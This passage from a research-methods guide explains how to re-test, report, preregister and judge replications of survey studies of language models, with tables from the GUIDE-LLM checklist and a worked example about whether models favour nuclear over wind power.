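The advice to add "Let's think step by step" is harder to classify. It failed on newer models, perhaps only because they reason step by step without being told to. The two older models that Vaugrante and colleagues added may have reasoned too poorly to benefit. Testing the models from the original study would be more informative.

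A claim can also be too broad from the start even if its numbers are correct, as with GPT-4o's low Yes rate on the trolley problem. Only testing the old version with new wordings could reveal this. If Himmelreich had tested only newer models, he might have concluded that OpenAI's models had become more utilitarian.

Queen and Zou's panel can help date a change when its older models still show the effect. If an effect is strong in models from July 2024 and weak in those from 2026, it was real and has faded. If none of the 20 models shows an effect that a paper reported in early 2023, the panel alone cannot show whether the effect disappeared before July 2024 or never existed.

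### When to re-test

Claims lasted anywhere from six weeks to more than three years, so no single expiry date would suit them all. The following rule adapts Iacono's division of claims to survey studies. Its intervals are a judgment based on Queen and Zou's results, and a claim that affects an important decision should be checked sooner.

| Type of claim | Example | When to re-test |
|---|---|---|
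| What one dated version did | "This version of GPT-4o refused to push in 97 of 100 runs" | Once, before the version's shutdown, to check the result |
| What models cannot do | "Language models fail at false-belief stories" | After every major release, and before repeating the claim in the present tense |
| How a product behaves | "ChatGPT refuses to give voting advice" | After any new version or known change to the product, and at least every few months |
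| A model's opinions or values | "Claude favours a carbon tax" | At each new version of that model |
| A general habit | "Models favour their own output when judging" | At each new generation of models, or once a year |
| An effect on people | "Users trust confident answers more" | When the model changes in a way that could alter the effect |

For the last type, the model's version may matter less than the feature that causes the effect. If people trust an answer because it sounds confident, there is little reason to repeat the study on a new model that sounds as confident as the old one, but there is reason to repeat it on one that regularly expresses doubt.

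Iacono suggests re-testing a new model on only a small set of cases chosen in advance, which he calls a sentinel bridge. The set should contain the cases most likely to change the conclusion. For a 40-question survey, a researcher could choose the questions behind the main claims, several on which the old model's answers were split, and two or three on which it always gave the same answer. Asking ten questions in four wordings each, with ten runs per wording, produces 400 answers.

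If the answers to the unanimous questions change, or the answers to the divided ones shift by more than their margins of error, the researcher should run the full survey. If neither happens, that is limited evidence that the original conclusion holds for the new model. Iacono notes that nobody yet knows how well such small sets of questions predict the result of a full re-run, so running the whole survey occasionally is worthwhile even when the selected questions show no change.

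## How to report a study and judge a replication

To replicate a study, researchers need to know exactly what the original researchers did, but papers often leave out basic facts such as the model version. A group of behavioural and computer scientists therefore agreed on a reporting checklist called GUIDE-LLM. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents the checklist and explains how the group chose the items.

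### Fourteen items to report

A core team of ten drafted 29 items and refined them using the Delphi method, in which experts vote independently in rounds and the organisers revise the proposals in between. In autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each item from "strongly exclude" to "strongly include", and the team cut and merged the list to 22. Then 80 experts, including 12 newcomers, voted to include or exclude each item. Fourteen items got the required majority of more than two thirds.

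| Item | Votes to include (%) | What to report in a survey study |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 98 | That the model is the object of study, and any other use, such as coding answers |
| Automation | 74 | Whether a person reviewed the outputs |
| Model | 100 | Developer, size, dated version and date of access |
| Access | 85 | Website, programming interface or local copy, and whether each question had its own conversation |
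| Settings | 94 | Temperature, length limit, reasoning level and number of runs |
| Customisation | 84 | Any extra training, web search or tools |
| Memory | 79 | Whether the model could draw on earlier conversations |
| Prompts | 99 | The exact text, and any changes made during the study |
| System-wide instructions | 88 | The system prompt, if the researcher can see it |
| Personal data | 75 | Usually nothing |
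| Human validation | 85 | Who checked the coded answers, how many they checked and how well they agreed |
| Post-processing | 78 | How software extracted the answers, and how refusals counted |
| Code | 85 | A link to the code |
| Competing interests | 73 | Funding, free access or other support from AI companies |

Someone replicating a small survey most needs the exact prompts, the dated model version, the settings and the means of access, because a direct replication is impossible without them. The means of access is easy to overlook but can change the results. GPT-4o, for example, strongly favoured its own name on the ChatGPT website but not through the API. The next most important detail is how the study processed the answers, since two people who treat refusals differently can get different results from the same answers.

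The saved answers are just as valuable, but an item on conversation transcripts got 53 of the 80 votes, one fewer than it needed. The experts also rejected items on the reasons for the prompt's design (36% in favour), comparison with other models or methods (49%) and the risk that the questions were in the training data (56%). Several of them said afterwards that they had voted for the items that apply to most studies rather than the most important ones. The checklist also covers research in which models label texts or talk to participants, so an item that is vital for survey studies could easily fail. All four items are now optional, but survey researchers should treat them as required.

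Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in the voting. The experts became co-authors, nobody could abstain in the second round, and 68 of the 80 experts worked in North America or Europe.

A study can also satisfy every item on the checklist and still be weak. Someone who asked one model one question once could complete it truthfully. The checklist is meant to make studies transparent, so it sets no minimum number of runs or prompt variants and no required accuracy for coding. The number of variants needed depends on how much the answers differ between them. Kishore's six to ten is a sensible starting point, but it comes from a tutorial with simulated data and is not an agreed standard.

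### What papers report in practice

An older audit gives some idea of the habits such checklists are meant to change. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, de Wynter (2024) used GPT-4o to label more than 2,000 papers released between 2020 and June 2024. More than half claimed a state-of-the-art result, meaning one better than any before, but only a quarter of those included a statistical test. Where applicable, 73% gave model versions and 68% released their materials.

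These figures are rough. In a hand check of 100 papers per question, GPT-4o was right about statistical tests 89% of the time and about released materials 74% of the time. It also repeatedly inserted remarks about downloading the film The Nun II.

De Wynter did not re-run any experiments, so the audit doesn't show how many results other researchers could reproduce. Releasing materials does not guarantee that others can reproduce a study. Angermeir and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the studies that seemed to supply complete code and data.

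A leading group of language-technology conferences has required a limitations section since 2022. De Wynter reports a 40% increase in papers with such a section between 2021 and 2022, after which the share held steady. The requirement is a plausible cause of the increase, but the audit did not compare these conferences with others. It also recorded only whether a section existed, and writing one is much easier than running a better experiment. Statistical tests and released materials became less common between 2023 and 2024.

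Later audits cover software engineering. According to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), the share of papers that reported settings such as temperature rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) covers 640 papers and describes persistent problems with accessing materials and running the code.

Papers still rarely report the exact model version. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92% of papers named the model but only 16% specified the version. That is far below the 73% in the earlier audit, probably in part because the 2026 study counted only dated releases, not labels such as "gpt-3.5". Only 23% of the papers mentioned prompting as a threat to their conclusions.

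### Registering the plan before the runs

Even when a researcher reports one prompt completely, readers can't tell how many others the researcher tried. Each extra version of an experiment takes money and time with human participants, but with a model it may take seconds and cost pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds of prompts and publish only one.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) uses anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen, to demonstrate the problem. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. By choosing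 which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move their estimates away from the number.

That range overstates the risk for most studies because it includes results for single questions, which researchers would usually average. But Messing cites a 2025 study of texts labelled by models, in which Baumann and colleagues found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

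Preregistration limits this freedom by having the researcher publish the hypothesis, methods and analysis with a date stamp before collecting the data, on a site such as OSF or AsPredicted. Horton and colleagues objected in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because it makes an undisclosed search easy. Sharing the final experiment's code doesn't solve this problem, because it omits the prompts that the researcher discarded.

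A researcher could still try many prompts and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a history of earlier tests, though its accuracy depends on the researcher's honesty.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter method. The researcher registers the plan and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so the researcher cannot have tuned the prompt to that model. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time.

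A prompt or setting counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. On the next model released, 74% of the hacks failed in the review task and 73% in the day task. In a preregistered test, six of seven hacks failed.

The food diary result is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. Some of the hacks may therefore have worked by luck, and those would often have failed on another model anyway. Thomas and colleagues report that the protection remained substantial in several further tests.

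Their method suits survey studies that make claims about language models in general. It can't test a claim about GPT-4o alone, and a failure on the next model might reflect a real difference between the two models.

### A plan for one claim

Suppose a post announces that "AI models favour nuclear power". Its author asked three models whether countries should build more "A. Nuclear power stations" or "B. Wind farms", with 20 runs each. Model 1 chose nuclear in 18 runs, Model 2 in 16 and Model 3 in 14. A replicator could register this plan:

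1. The claim is that language models prefer nuclear power to wind power when they have to choose.
2. The models are the three original versions and a fourth model from another developer.
3. The prompts are the original and five paraphrases, each with the options in both orders. A version with a "No preference" option is an extension, and the replicator will analyse it separately.
4. Software codes any answer that gives only a letter or the text of an option. Two people code the rest without knowing which model wrote them.
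5. Refusals stay in the total. The replicator repeats a run only if a technical fault left the answer empty, and only once.
6. A model passes if it chooses nuclear in more than half its runs on at least five of the six wordings, with both orders combined. The claim holds if at least three of the four models pass.
7. The plan lists every prompt that the replicator has already tried, with the results.

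With ten runs per wording, a model that chose at random would pass about 3% of the time.

The plan can also include rules for handling surprising results, as long as the replicator writes them before seeing any results. For example, it could say that if a model's results on any two wordings differ by more than 50 points, the replicator will write and test six more wordings. Replicators can still report unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory.

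### Deciding what counts as success

Researchers need to choose the criterion for a successful replication in advance because reasonable criteria give different results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 criteria to a large set of replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion.

The same thing can happen with a single result. Suppose the replicator repeats the original prompt and Model 3 chooses nuclear in 11 of 20 runs, down from 14.

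| Criterion | Does the replication succeed? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear wins more than half the runs | Yes, with 55% |
| Nuclear's share is significantly above 50% | No, but neither was the original's |
| The two results do not differ significantly | Yes, the gap is 15 points, plus or minus 30 |
| Nuclear wins at least 60% of the runs | No |

The third criterion is very lenient when the studies are small. The replication would still have succeeded if Model 3 had chosen nuclear in only nine runs, fewer than it chose wind. The second criterion is too strict, since a small replication can easily miss a real preference. A better criterion combines the direction of the result with a minimum size that would matter in practice. The replicator then collects enough runs to detect an effect of that size.

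### Matching outcomes to conclusions

| Outcome | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The same version and prompts give the same result | The original result was probably not due to chance | Test prompt variants, since the wording may have produced the answer |
| The same prompts give a different result | One result was unusual, or the version, software, filters or coding changed | Code both sets of answers by the same rules, then compare refusals and answer lengths |
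| Prompt variants disagree | The claim holds only for some wordings | Check that the variants ask the same question, then name the wording in the claim |
| Other models disagree | The claim is about particular models | Check for formatting and coding errors, then name the models |
| Newer models disagree | The claim does not extend to current models, though it may have been true of older ones | Re-run the original version if it still exists, and date the claim |
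| The answers agree but behaviour does not | The study measured stated answers, which do not predict this behaviour | Check that the task calls for the claimed trait, then limit the claim to answers |

Several of these outcomes can occur together. If the original prompt gives a different result on the original version, the replicator should look into that first, because whatever changed may also have affected the variants.

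Variants often give different results, at least in small models. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open models on personality questionnaires, varying five parts of the prompt. Only the persona should have affected the answers. For most models and most questions, the other four parts explained more of the variation than the persona did. The gap was smaller in the larger models but did not disappear.

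### Testing the claim on a small budget

The claim "AI models favour nuclear power" can first be corrected without new data. The original study supports a narrower claim: "With one wording, three models each chose nuclear power over wind power in 14 to 18 of 20 runs." Across all 60 runs, the models chose nuclear 80% of the time, with an interval of 68% to 88%, but that interval applies only to this prompt and these three models.

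Suppose the replicator can afford 400 new answers. The table gives the first four checks in order, with invented results.

| Check | New answers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt again | 60 | Nuclear in 17 of 20 | Nuclear in 17 of 20 | Nuclear in 11 of 20 |
| Options reversed | 60 | Nuclear in 18 of 20 | Nuclear in 14 of 20 | Nuclear in 3 of 20 |
| Five paraphrases, each in both orders | 150 | Nuclear wins on all 5 | Nuclear wins on 4 | Nuclear wins on 2 |
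| "No preference" added | 60 | Nuclear in 15 of 20 | Nuclear in 2 of 20 | Nuclear in 0 of 20 |

The last 70 answers come from the fourth model, which gets all six wordings and prefers wind on five of them.

Reversing the options comes early because it needs few resources and can overturn a result by itself, as it does for Model 3. Running the original prompt in the same session makes the comparison fair. The paraphrases get the most answers because the original study used only one wording. Adding a "No preference" option then separates a preference from a forced guess. The fourth model comes last because it would add little if the result had already failed to replicate on the first three.

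Models 1 and 2 pass the registered test, and Model 3 and the fourth model fail. The claim needed three passes, so it does not hold. The evidence supports a longer version:

"In December 2026, Model 1 chose nuclear power more often than wind power on all six wordings, and usually chose it even when 'No preference' was an option. Model 2 chose nuclear more often on five wordings, but rarely when 'No preference' was an option. Model 3's answers depended on the order of the options, and a fourth model usually chose wind."

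Limiting a claim to named models also makes it easier to support. In Kishore's simulated data, the average over four prompts and three models has a reliability of 0.98 for a claim about those three models and 0.93 for a claim about capable models in general.

None of these checks tests behaviour. With more money, the replicator could ask each model to draft an energy plan for a country and measure how much new capacity it gives to each source. The plans would take longer to code than survey answers, and the replicator would have to vary the country's climate and existing power stations so that they did not determine the result. Until someone does this, an accurate headline would be "Two of four AI models favour nuclear over wind when they have to choose".
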